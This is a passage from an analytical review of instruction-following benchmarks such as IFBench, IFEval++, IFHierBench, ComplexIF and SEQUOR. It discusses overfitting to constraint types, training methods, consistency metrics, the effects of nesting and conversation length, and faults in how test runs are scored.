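Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have *overfitted* to IFEval's constraints, which means they have learned to follow those 25 types but not constraints in general. They argue that the task and the scoring are the same in both benchmarks and only the constraints differ. Overfitting is plausible because many developers train on constraints like IFEval's.

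However, the new constraints are probably harder as well as less familiar, since Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging ones. Most people would find it much harder to write only in words of prime length than to write at least 400 words, whether or not they had practised either. A model that had practised neither benchmark's constraint types would probably also do worse on IFBench. Claude 4 Sonnet's 49-point gap is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of overfitting than to a measurement of it.

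The gap may be smaller for o3 because it learned the general skill better, or because its long reasoning helps with constraints that need counting and planning.

To test cleanly whether IFBench's types are harder or just unfamiliar, one could train one copy of a model on IFEval's types and another on IFBench's, then score both copies on both benchmarks. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, each copy would do well on the types it was trained on and badly on the others. If IFBench's types were harder, even the copy trained on them would struggle with them. Pyatkin and colleagues ran fairly similar training experiments, but they never trained on IFBench's own types.

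### Training on other constraints

The experiments use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each training prompt, checkers score them, and GRPO makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average for that prompt. The reward adds up the constraints that an answer meets, so an answer that meets four out of five earns more than one that meets three. Prompt-level accuracy would give both answers zero. Partial credit lets a model learn from a prompt with many constraints before it ever meets all of them.

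The training prompts combine ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new constraint types. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

#### How separate the training types are

Pyatkin and colleagues say that the 29 training types do not overlap with the test types, but their published lists include close neighbours and one exact match:

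| Training type in IFTrain | Test type in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Use a keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use several keywords, each a different number of times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than N times |

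The exact match has little effect on the total score, because if the 58 types are about equally common, each accounts for about five of the 300 prompts, or less than two percentage points. The near matches matter more for interpreting the results. A model that has practised writing one palindrome is better prepared to write ten, so good scores after this training are evidence that skills carry over to related constraints, but weaker evidence that they carry over to completely new ones.

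#### Results of the training

The table gives scores before and after training for three models that already followed instructions, but only scores after training for three base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, so Pyatkin and colleagues could not test it beforehand.

| Starting model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | IFBench before (%) | IFBench after (%) |
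|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

All three instruction-following models gained 14 to 28 points on IFBench, but the general quality of their answers fell somewhat. After about a day of training, these small models scored about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet, or slightly better. Differences of a few points mean little here. Xu and colleagues put the margin of error at about 5.6 points for a score near 45% on 300 prompts, and the project's leaderboard scores for some of these trained models differ from the paper's by up to three points.

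The base models did best on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues trained these models to think before answering, and they attribute the result to that reasoning. But the base models and the models they were compared with also had different starting points and different limits on answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Tülu's gains were uneven. Its pass rate on IFBench's constraints about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, which suggests that its low initial rate was largely due to lack of practice. Practice on related types raised its rate on counting constraints only from 45.3% to 53.1%. The trained Qwen2.5 base model reached 67.7% on the same constraints, so a model of this size can do better.

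#### Which kinds of practice carry over

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of IFEval types in the training data, adding 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of them to the 29 IFTrain types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less. This is good evidence that training on IFEval's types improved performance on those types more than on unfamiliar constraints.

Models don't need to train on every type of constraint, though. Removing IFEval's constraints on capital letters or on layout from the training data barely changed IFEval scores, and one model trained this way still reached 89.65%. Removing the constraints on length or keywords lowered scores more. Some new constraints are therefore less unfamiliar than they look, because training on other types already teaches the skills they require.

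Changing only the numbers inside the constraints gives an even more direct test of overfitting. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the test used values from 1 to 20. Pyatkin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training values:

| Training values | Example for the sentence limit | Result on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as the test | 1 to 20 | Good |
| Different range | 20 to 40 | Consistently lower |
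| Wider range that includes the test's | Such as 1 to 40 | As good as the same range, and often better |

Every row uses the same type of constraint, so an unfamiliar type cannot explain the lower score in the middle row. The model had partly learned to handle particular values. A tier of familiar constraints with unusual numbers could therefore be harder than it looks, although a limit of three sentences may also be harder to meet than a limit of 30 for other reasons.

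Training on prompts with more constraints also helped. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. A maximum of five or six gave better results than three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. The best IFBench scores also came from training with more than one constraint per prompt. More constraints per prompt may help because the model then trains on more of them with each answer it writes.

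They also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers. Both methods used the same prompts and checkers.

| Starting point for Tülu 3 8B | Method | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After supervised training and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

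GRPO was 9 to 10 points better on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points better on IFBench, a difference within the margin of error. One method can therefore be clearly better than another at teaching familiar constraints but make little difference on unfamiliar ones.

The DPO data was also biased towards easy prompts because, as with ComplexIF's filter, requiring a successful answer removed mostly hard prompts. A good answer had to meet every constraint, and the five models that wrote the answers did this only 6% to 26% of the time. Among the prompts they answered with every constraint met, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five.

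The experiments show that models learn particular constraint types, and even particular numbers, more readily than they learn to follow constraints in general, which is a weaker claim than the one Pyatkin and colleagues make. The trained models still scored 24 to 48 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval, and the experiments cannot show how much of that gap is due to unfamiliar constraint types and how much to harder ones. The alphabet story in ComplexIF, which 12 of 14 models never completed, is one of IFBench's types and would probably be hard for most models even with practice.

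### Current scores and what they mean

The best published IFBench scores are now much higher. On November 23, 2026, Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 each scored 82.9%, and no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was in the top three.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these are prompt-level results under loose scoring, averaged over five answers to each of 294 questions. Liquid AI uses all 300 original prompts, which alone could make its scores differ slightly. Grok 4.3's 0.4-point lead amounts to about one question. But the 14-point rise since o3's 69.3% in 2025, also under loose scoring, is too large to be noise.

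Scores on the same benchmark are much lower under other settings. Xu and colleagues measured Gemma 4 31B's loose score of 55.0% with reasoning turned off, while some of the top models on the leaderboard reason before they answer. Anyone comparing two IFBench scores therefore also needs to know whether each model had reasoning turned on.

Rising scores are harder to interpret now that the training materials are public. *LIFT* describes IFTrain as a training set that reuses the checkers as rewards, and Wei and colleagues have used it to train their own models. The 58 test types and their checkers are also public, so a developer could generate thousands of new prompts from those types without copying any from the test.

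In the 2025 experiments, training on related constraint types raised small models' scores by at least as much as the top score has risen since. This doesn't show that the makers of Grok or MiniMax-M3 trained this way, but an 83% score in 2026 is weaker evidence of general skill than it would have been in July 2025, when the constraints were new to every model. The improvement still helps people who need those constraints. But unfamiliar constraints gradually become familiar, so the test's builders have to keep some types private or write new ones from time to time.

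Training without format constraints can also raise the score. Wei and colleagues trained two models only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and then sampled 32 answers to each instruction-following prompt.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in average pass rate | Change in share of prompts passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 points | −9.8 points |
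| | IFBench | +3.2 points | −6.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 points | −11.4 points |
| | IFBench | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |

The average rose even though the models could solve fewer prompts. On many prompts that a model had passed only some of the time, its results moved towards always passing or always failing. The IFBench gains are small, and Wei and colleagues trained each model only once, but the pattern is the same in all four rows. A score based on one answer per prompt cannot show whether a model has learned to meet more constraints or has become more consistent on those it could already meet.

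### Ten versions of every IFEval prompt

IFEval++ tests consistency by varying the prompts. It comes from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, the paper that also listed faults in IFEval. Its researchers call different versions of a request *cousin prompts*. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts they had a language model write nine cousins, three of each kind:

| Kind of cousin | What changes | Example |
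|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Write a blog post about sleeping well, in at least 400 words |
| Rephrased | Only the wording | Write a blog-style article on the best strategies for a good night's sleep, at least 400 words long |
| Distractor | An extra constraint, which the checker ignores | The original, plus a request for plain text with one blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfigured | The numbers in the constraint, or the task | The same blog post in around 450 words |

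If a constraint has no number to change, as with JSON, the researchers changed the task instead.

Automatic rewriting can introduce errors, so a second model checked every cousin. It was given the code that would score the answers, which made mismatches between a prompt and its checker easier to spot. In a test on 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, it caught 2,997. Accidental errors may be subtler than deliberate ones, but GPT-5 passed all ten versions of most prompts, so the large majority must be possible to satisfy.

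The main score is called *reliable@k*. For one group of *k* cousin prompts:

reliable@*k* = 1 if the answers to all *k* prompts pass, otherwise 0

The benchmark uses strict scoring and averages this score over the 541 groups. With *k* = 1, it is ordinary prompt-level accuracy on the original prompts. With *k* = 10, a model gets no credit for a group if it fails any of the ten versions.

The researchers tested 46 models, and the table gives results for four of them. Each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with its three cousins of one kind.

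| Model | Original only (%) | With rephrased (%) | With distractors (%) | With reconfigured (%) | All ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure is a relative drop of up to 61.8%, for Qwen3 0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, or about 36 percentage points. That figure also covers prompt variants with added or altered demands. When only the wording changed, Qwen3 0.6B lost 17 points, GPT-5 lost 5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.2.

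Some models ranked very differently on IFEval and IFEval++. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++, so the two scores measure partly different things. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten versions of 71.0% of the prompts, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B. The difference between the two models was smaller on IFEval.

### Why the fall measures consistency

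A reliable@10 score cannot exceed accuracy on the original prompts, because a model that fails an original fails the whole group, even if it passes all nine cousin prompts. The score would therefore be lower than that accuracy even if the cousins were exactly as hard as the originals, unless the model passed or failed all ten prompts in each group together.

Suppose two models each pass 90% of the prompts. The first fails every version of one request in ten and passes all the others, so its reliable@10 score is 90%. The second fails one of the ten versions of every request, so its score is 0%. The scores differ only because the failures are distributed differently.

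Real models are between these extremes. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten 66% of the time, but its actual score is 78.4%. For Qwen3 0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, but its actual score is 22.2%. Models therefore often get the same result on different versions of a request, even the models whose scores fall the most.

The paper's pilot experiment separates consistency from difficulty. It used 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts. Any answer that fits within 600 words also fits within 610, so the second constraint is no harder to satisfy. The model failed because the small change led it to write a different, longer answer.

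In the full benchmark, scores on some cousin prompts may fall partly because those prompts are harder. In the blog example, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", which is a narrower target, and "around" was the most difficult kind of limit in the pilot. A distractor adds another constraint, and models tend to meet each constraint less often when a prompt has more of them. The rephrased prompts are the best test of consistency because their constraints stay the same.

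Comparing the average pass rate on cousin prompts with the rate on the originals would show whether the cousins are harder. Measuring how much the wording matters would also require giving the model the same prompt ten times with some randomness in its answers. The main results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt should normally give the same answer. If repeating prompts with randomness led to as many failures as rephrasing them, the wording would not be the main cause of the failures.

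Choosing among several answers can eliminate many failures. When Qwen3 4B wrote three answers to each prompt and a checker picked one that passed, its reliable@10 score was higher than Llama 3.3 70B's score with one answer. The smaller model could therefore meet the constraints in most prompts, but not on every attempt. Developers can use the same method for constraints that can be checked while the model is running, such as a word limit or JSON, but it takes more compute because the model has to write more answers.

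It is hard to predict which versions a model will fail. The researchers asked two Qwen models to rate their confidence before answering, then measured how often a prompt the model followed had a higher rating than one it did not. The rates were 55% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations reached 76% for both, so the activations contain some information about the outcome before the answer begins, but the models' ratings hardly reflect it.

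Training can also improve consistency. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on more cousins of IFEval prompts, and its reliable@10 score rose above 45% after 200 steps. Training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered the score. But they had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the model trained on other versions of the same 541 requests. The gain may not carry over to requests that did not appear in its training data in any form.

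## Hard tiers made from nested sections and longer conversations

Most constraints described so far apply to a whole answer to a single prompt, but many real requests are more complicated. A developer may want a JSON object in which each field has its own limits, and a user may set a rule in the first message and expect the model to still follow it ten messages later. Test builders have used both situations to make harder tiers. Deeper nesting and longer conversations usually add constraints, though, so a lower score may be due to the number of constraints alone.

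### How a checker descends into an answer

Mao and Chen released IFHierBench in July 2026. The headline from earlier, which must include "report" and "policy" in at most 60 characters, belongs to a prompt that asks for a news brief based on an article. The answer must be a JSON object with two keys, `headline` and `bullets`. The bullets must be a list of three items, each with at most 15 words. This answer would pass:

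```
{"headline": "New report backs policy on night buses",
 "bullets": ["Council publishes the report on Tuesday",
             "Buses would run every half hour",
             "Fares stay the same until spring"]}
```

The checker starts with the whole answer and works inwards:

1. Read the answer as JSON.
2. Confirm that the object has both keys.
3. Take the text stored under `headline`, look for the two words and count the characters.
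4. Take the list stored under `bullets` and count its items.
5. Take each item and count its words.

A checker that searched the whole answer for "report" would accept the word in a bullet even if the headline lacked it. Working inwards prevents this mistake but makes every inner check depend on the layers around it. If the model wrote the bullets as one long string, the checker would find no items, so the limits on them would fail while the headline still passed. If the model put "Here is your brief:" before the opening brace, step 1 and every other constraint would fail, although the headline and bullets were unchanged. This is harsh, but a program that expected JSON would reject the same answer.

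### Scores at four depths

IFHierBench has 600 prompts, with 150 at each of four depths. One task at depth 0 is to write a poem about a curious cat, all in lowercase. One at depth 3 is to write a riddle in a JSON object that contains another object, which contains a list of three different items, the second in lowercase. Mao and Chen tested seven models under strict scoring, and the table gives both kinds of accuracy for four of them.

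| Model | Accuracy (%) | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Prompt-level | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| | Constraint-level | 95.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt-level | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| | Constraint-level | 93.0 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Prompt-level | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
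| | Constraint-level | 80.4 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt-level | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| | Constraint-level | 71.0 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 31.4 | 37.7 |

All seven models lost between 37 and 53 points of prompt-level accuracy from depth 0 to depth 1. Later drops were smaller. GPT-5.5 fell by 6 points and then 8, each within the margin of error for 150 prompts, but its combined 14-point drop from depth 1 to depth 3 is outside that margin.

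Mao and Chen attribute the lead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their size and amount of training data, but the comparison does not isolate either factor. Those two were also the only models set to high reasoning effort, and two of the others ran in compressed versions on a single graphics card.

Gemini-3-Flash passed 33.2% of prompts but only 24.1% of constraints, even though an answer that passes a prompt meets all its constraints. At every depth, its constraint-level accuracy is higher than its prompt-level accuracy. The order reverses only in the overall figures, because prompt-level accuracy gives each depth equal weight, while constraint-level accuracy gives more weight to the deeper prompts, which have more constraints and on which Gemini did worst. A plain average of its four constraint-level scores would be 38.2%. Mao and Chen explain that Gemini tends to get the outer structure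 wrong and so loses everything inside it, which brings the two figures close together but cannot by itself make the constraint figure lower.

### Depth and number of constraints rise together

The same weighting makes it possible to estimate how many constraints there are at each depth. A model's overall constraint-level accuracy is an average of its scores at the four depths, weighted by the number of constraints at each. One set of weights reproduces the overall figures of all seven models to within about 0.1 points:

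| Depth | Estimated share of all constraints | Compared with depth 0 | Constraints in the paper's sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | About 3 times | 3 |
| 2 | 30% | About 4 times | 3 |
| 3 | 42% | About 6 times | 6 |

The sample prompts have fewer constraints than average. At depth 0, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 21.3% of prompts but only 7.0% of constraints. Every failed prompt has at least one failed constraint, so the average prompt at that depth has at least 21.3/7.0 ≈ 3 constraints. Based on the estimated ratios, the average prompt at depth 3 has at least 18 constraints.

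These results therefore cannot separate the effect of nesting depth from the effect of the number of constraints. Mao and Chen attribute the steep first drop to training data in which most constraints are flat, but the first level of nesting also roughly triples the number of constraints.

The scores suggest that failed answers tend to miss many constraints at once. If GPT-5.5 met each constraint at depth 3 independently 66.9% of the time, it would almost never meet 18 at once. It passed 35.3% of prompts, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in some answers. At depth 1, it failed 50.7% of prompts and 40.2% of constraints, so a failed answer missed about four fifths of its constraints on average, assuming failed prompts are no larger than others. The same calculation gives 98% for Gemini-3-Flash at depth 3. Most of these failed answers had an error near the outermost level of the structure,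 rather than one missed word limit in an otherwise correct structure.

The results by type of constraint suggest that the losses probably happen mostly when the checker tries to read the JSON or find a section, before it tests any constraint. The hardest of the 35 types is an exact character length, which GPT-5.5 met 90% of the time and Gemini 78%. Gemini met each of the five hardest types at least 78% of the time. Its overall rate could not then be 24% unless the figures by type left out constraints in parts that the checker could not reach. Required keys and list lengths are also not among the hardest types.

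A model can fail at that point by wrapping valid JSON in a code fence. The checker in Mao and Chen's example uses Python's standard JSON reader, which rejects a fence. If the full checkers do the same, part of the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 comes from the fences and not from difficulty with nesting. Rescoring the stored answers with the fences removed would show whether this is the case.

Mao and Chen also looked at the reasoning that GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote before answering the depth-3 prompts. On about two thirds of these prompts, the models dealt with one branch of the structure before moving to the next, instead of working level by level. This may only reflect the prompts, which also describe the structure one branch at a time.

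### Constraints elsewhere in the document

*LIFT*, from October 2026, comes closer to separating nesting from the number of constraints. Its benchmark requires a Markdown document with a given outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. It must also cover certain subjects, and a language model judges whether it does. The benchmark has 784 tasks, and 17 models answered each one eight times.

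The outlines stay the same while the number of constraints rises through four tiers, from "few" to "numerous". The researchers could therefore compare sections with the same number of constraints but different numbers elsewhere in the document. The table shows how much a section's score changed with each step up in tier.

| Model | Long documents | Short documents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.2% | −0.9% |
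| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.7% | −1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.1% | −4.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | −4.1% | −7.0% |

Three steps separate the lowest tier from the highest, so on average extra constraints elsewhere lower GPT-5.5's score on a section by about 4 or 5% and GPT-5 nano's by about 16%. Constraints on one section therefore have little effect on how well strong models follow those on another. This makes it less likely that the number of constraints explains GPT-5.5's 35-point fall in constraint-level accuracy at the first level of nesting in IFHierBench, and more likely that broken outer layers do. The comparison is rough because LIFT uses Markdown headings, which are harder to break than JSON.

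LIFT's overall scores look much better than IFHierBench's. GPT-5.5 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on the tiers with outlines. But these scores give partial credit:

score = 0.1 × (share of outline constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of other constraints met)

A model that met each of 20 constraints 95% of the time, independently, would score 0.95 here but meet all 20 in only 36% of its documents. The judge is also lenient, accepting 45 of the 78 passages that people had rejected.

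Two further tiers drop the outline and apply every constraint to the whole document. They have far fewer constraints, yet GPT-5.5 scores only 0.71 on them, the same as GPT-5 nano. The difference between the two formats remains for almost every model when both are limited to tasks with at most ten constraints. *LIFT* concludes that constraints on a whole answer are the hardest kind, possibly because a rule such as "use this word three to six times" is easier to follow in a short section than throughout a long document. Some tasks may also contain contradictions, since nothing checks whether their constraints conflict. Contradictions cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 scores 0.84 on the same tasks.

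### Constraints stated over several turns

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues tested models on constraints that users state at different points in a conversation. The program-checked part of their ComplexIF benchmark has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints and four to ten user turns. The first constraint is always in the opening message, and any others come later. The model under test writes only the last answer. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier answers when the benchmark was built, so every model is given the same conversation.

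In one conversation, the user first asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. In the third turn, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In the fourth, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed. Claude Opus 4.6's answer reflected both rules but failed because one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

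Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the best overall score of the 14 models, at 48.4%. Prompt-level accuracy fell for every model with each added constraint:

| Model | 1 constraint (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 |
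| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 |

The open-weight models ran with reasoning turned off where possible, which lowered their scores. About 4% of the proprietary models' answers were empty, in some cases because a provider's filter had blocked the prompt. Empty answers count as failures, so these models lost some points too.

Constraint-level accuracy did not fall, averaging 33.4% with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints lowers scores by creating more chances to miss one, not by making each one harder to meet.

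The independence prediction can be calculated for each model in two ways and then averaged, using the pass rates for tasks with a single constraint or the rates inside the stacks:

| Constraints | Predicted from single-constraint tasks | Predicted from rates inside the stacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 17% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 12.5% |

The measured scores are higher than predicted in every case. Xu and colleagues attribute this to failures clustering in the harder tasks, which fits the third column well. Clustering does not explain why predictions from single-constraint tasks are even lower, or why a constraint would be easier to meet in a pair than alone.

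#### How the solvability filter affects the comparison

The likely reason is the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model solved it at least once in eight tries, which removes combinations that interfere badly. Suppose a model meets any constraint 40% of the time when it is alone. In half of all pairs, the two constraints get along and the rate stays at 40%. In the other half they interfere, and the rate drops to 10%. If the same model also does the filtering, the results are as follows:

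| Kind of pair | Rate for each constraint | Both met in one try | Chance of keeping the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 40% | 16% | 75% |
| Interfering | 10% | 1% | 8% |

Before filtering, half of all pairs show strong interference, and the average rate is 25% for pairs, compared with 40% for single constraints. After filtering, 91% of the remaining pairs are compatible, their average rate is 37%, and strong interference is almost absent from the results.

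The flat constraint-level accuracy in ComplexIF is therefore evidence only about combinations that a strong model has already managed. It does not contradict Vasileva's finding that pass rates fall as stacks grow, because her stacks were larger and included very hard combinations. Rebalancing the ComplexIF tasks also changed which types of constraint appear alone and which appear together, so the three groups of tasks are not equally difficult in other respects.

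### Four to ten turns

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length. The average pass rate rose by 0.53 points with each extra turn (standard error 0.46), which is consistent with no change. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, so the pass rate is unlikely to fall by more than about 2 points between four turns and ten. Models also met constraints stated in the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer.

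The shortest conversations have four turns, so these results do not measure the effect of going from one turn to four. A comparison with IFBench, the source of the constraints, suggests that scores may drop in that range. Seven open-weight models scored 28% to 51% on IFBench's single prompts under strict scoring, but 5 to 14 points lower on the ComplexIF tasks with only one constraint, even though the solvability filter should have made those tasks easier. Being in a conversation may make a constraint harder to follow even if the exact number of turns does not matter. However, the two benchmarks also differ in their requests and in how often each constraint appears.

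The fixed earlier answers may also help the model. In the poem conversation, every earlier answer follows the rules in force, so the model has correct examples in its context. In a real conversation, the context would contain the model's own earlier answers, including any mistakes.

### Conversations in which the model sees its own answers

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns IFEval prompts into 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, with the model's own earlier answers kept in the conversation. The second and third messages each add one constraint, and programs check whether the latest answer meets all the constraints so far. The score averages strict and loose versions of prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy. Among the 14 models tested, o1-preview's score fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 78.3% in the second and 70.7% in the third, while GPT-4o's fell from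 84.3% in the first to 63.1% in the third.

Each turn adds a constraint, so scores would fall somewhat even if models met each constraint as reliably as before. IFEval prompts average about 1.5 constraints, which makes about 3.5 by the third turn. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, independently, its first score would be the average of 90% and 0.9^1.5 = 85%, or about 88%, almost exactly o1-preview's first score. Its third would be the average of 90% and 0.9^3.5 = 69%, or about 80%. That accounts for 8 of the 17 points o1-preview lost. The rest must come from constraints becoming harder to meet, and He and colleagues found that models increasingly broke rules they had followed in earlier turns.

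Harada and colleagues also saw performance decline when they added ManyIFEval's constraints one turn at a time, much as it did when a single prompt contained them all.

The best models have since almost closed this gap. In 2026, Bonás and colleagues tested models in three-turn Portuguese conversations with accumulating constraints. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 100% in the first turn and 96% in the third. A reasoning version of Qwen3 235B fell from 92% to 68%, so three turns are still enough to distinguish some models.

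### Fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 50 turns in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as avoiding the word "and" or replying in Dutch, and built 1,400 conversations in which an imaginary person asks questions over a day. A turn passes if the answer meets every constraint in force. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first turn to the last, in percentage points.

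| What the user does | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| States one constraint in turn 1 | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| States three constraints in turn 1 | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| Replaces the constraint every ten turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| Adds a constraint every ten turns, up to three | −65.4 | −40.0 |
| Adds and replaces constraints at random | −27.2 | −9.0 |

The top row is the cleanest test of length because it has only one constraint throughout. The fourth row also includes the effect of going from one constraint to three. But once all three applied, models did worse than when the user had stated all three at the start.

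A language model judged these answers, since many of the constraints, such as being snarky, are not verifiable. The judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of good answers in a trial, which would lower scores for three constraints more than scores for one. But it grades each turn separately, so its mistakes probably do not explain a decline over time.

Some conversations also became too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The oldest messages then dropped out, possibly including the one that stated the constraint. This may have affected GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations in the first setting averaged 95,000 tokens. It cannot explain much of the 40-point decline for Gemma 3 27B, whose conversations averaged 31,000 tokens, far below the 128,000 or more that most of the tested models can read.

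Replacing the constraint brought average accuracy back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore does not stop a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start. By turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, models had lost almost as much accuracy as they did over 49 turns with a single constraint. This may be because models imitate the dozens of earlier answers written under other rules.

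These results conflict with ComplexIF less than they seem to. A loss of 26 points over 49 turns is about half a point per turn, or 3 points between four turns and ten, which is only slightly more than would be consistent with the ComplexIF results. At Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate of decline, the loss would be little more than 1 point, too small for ComplexIF to detect. The fixed answers in ComplexIF may explain some of the remaining difference. Running Canaverde and colleagues' conversations with correct earlier answers in place of the model's own would show how much of the decline comes from models copying their own mistakes.

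## Finding out why a model fails the hard tier

A model may score low on a hard tier for reasons that have little to do with following instructions. It may have reached its output limit before finishing its answer, or the checkers may have read the wrong text. It makes sense to look for these faults first, because doing so takes only the stored answers. Comparing scores across tiers also takes little effort. After both checks, it makes sense to rerun the model with a change, such as more tries or more reasoning, to see what restores the score.

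### Faults in the test run

Many models reason before they answer, and testers usually limit the reasoning and the answer together to a fixed number of tokens. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning leaves no answer to check. Prompts with many constraints probably take more reasoning, so cut-offs can be more common in a hard tier and be mistaken for trouble following the constraints.

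Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning on and greedy decoding, fell into repetitive loops and hit its 32,000-token limit on 907 of the 1,245 program-checked tasks in ComplexIF. It therefore could not have scored above 27%, however well it followed instructions. With Qwen's recommended sampling settings, which add randomness and penalise repetition, it hit the limit on only 2.1% of tasks.

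The next step is to check whether the program found the answer. When a response lacked the required answer tags, Vasileva's checkers judged the whole response. Twelve of the 15 models she tested used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them only 73% of the time and Kimi K2.6 only 67%. Without tags, the checkers may count the reasoning towards a word limit, or find a banned letter in a sentence where the model restates the ban.

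An extraction program can pick out the wrong text even when a model tags its answer correctly. Vasileva's program originally took the first pair of tags in a response, so if a model quoted the instruction about tags while reasoning, the checkers evaluated the quotation instead of the answer. This affected more than 7,500 verdicts. Another fault made the program misread responses that contained several JSON objects, which caused 1,051 false failures on a logic puzzle. Vasileva estimated that fixing it would raise DeepSeek's pass rate on that puzzle from 15% to 59%. She corrected both faults before her final analysis.

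A tester can count how many answers in each tier are empty, reached the limit or lack tags. If these make up 5% of the easy tier and 25% of the hard tier, they could account for up to 20 points of the gap.

### DeepSeek's two equal scores

DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall results in Constraint Saturation Evaluation look odd because its prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy are both 22.4%. Most models score much higher on individual constraints than on full prompts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, met 46.4% of constraints but passed only 12.4% of prompts.

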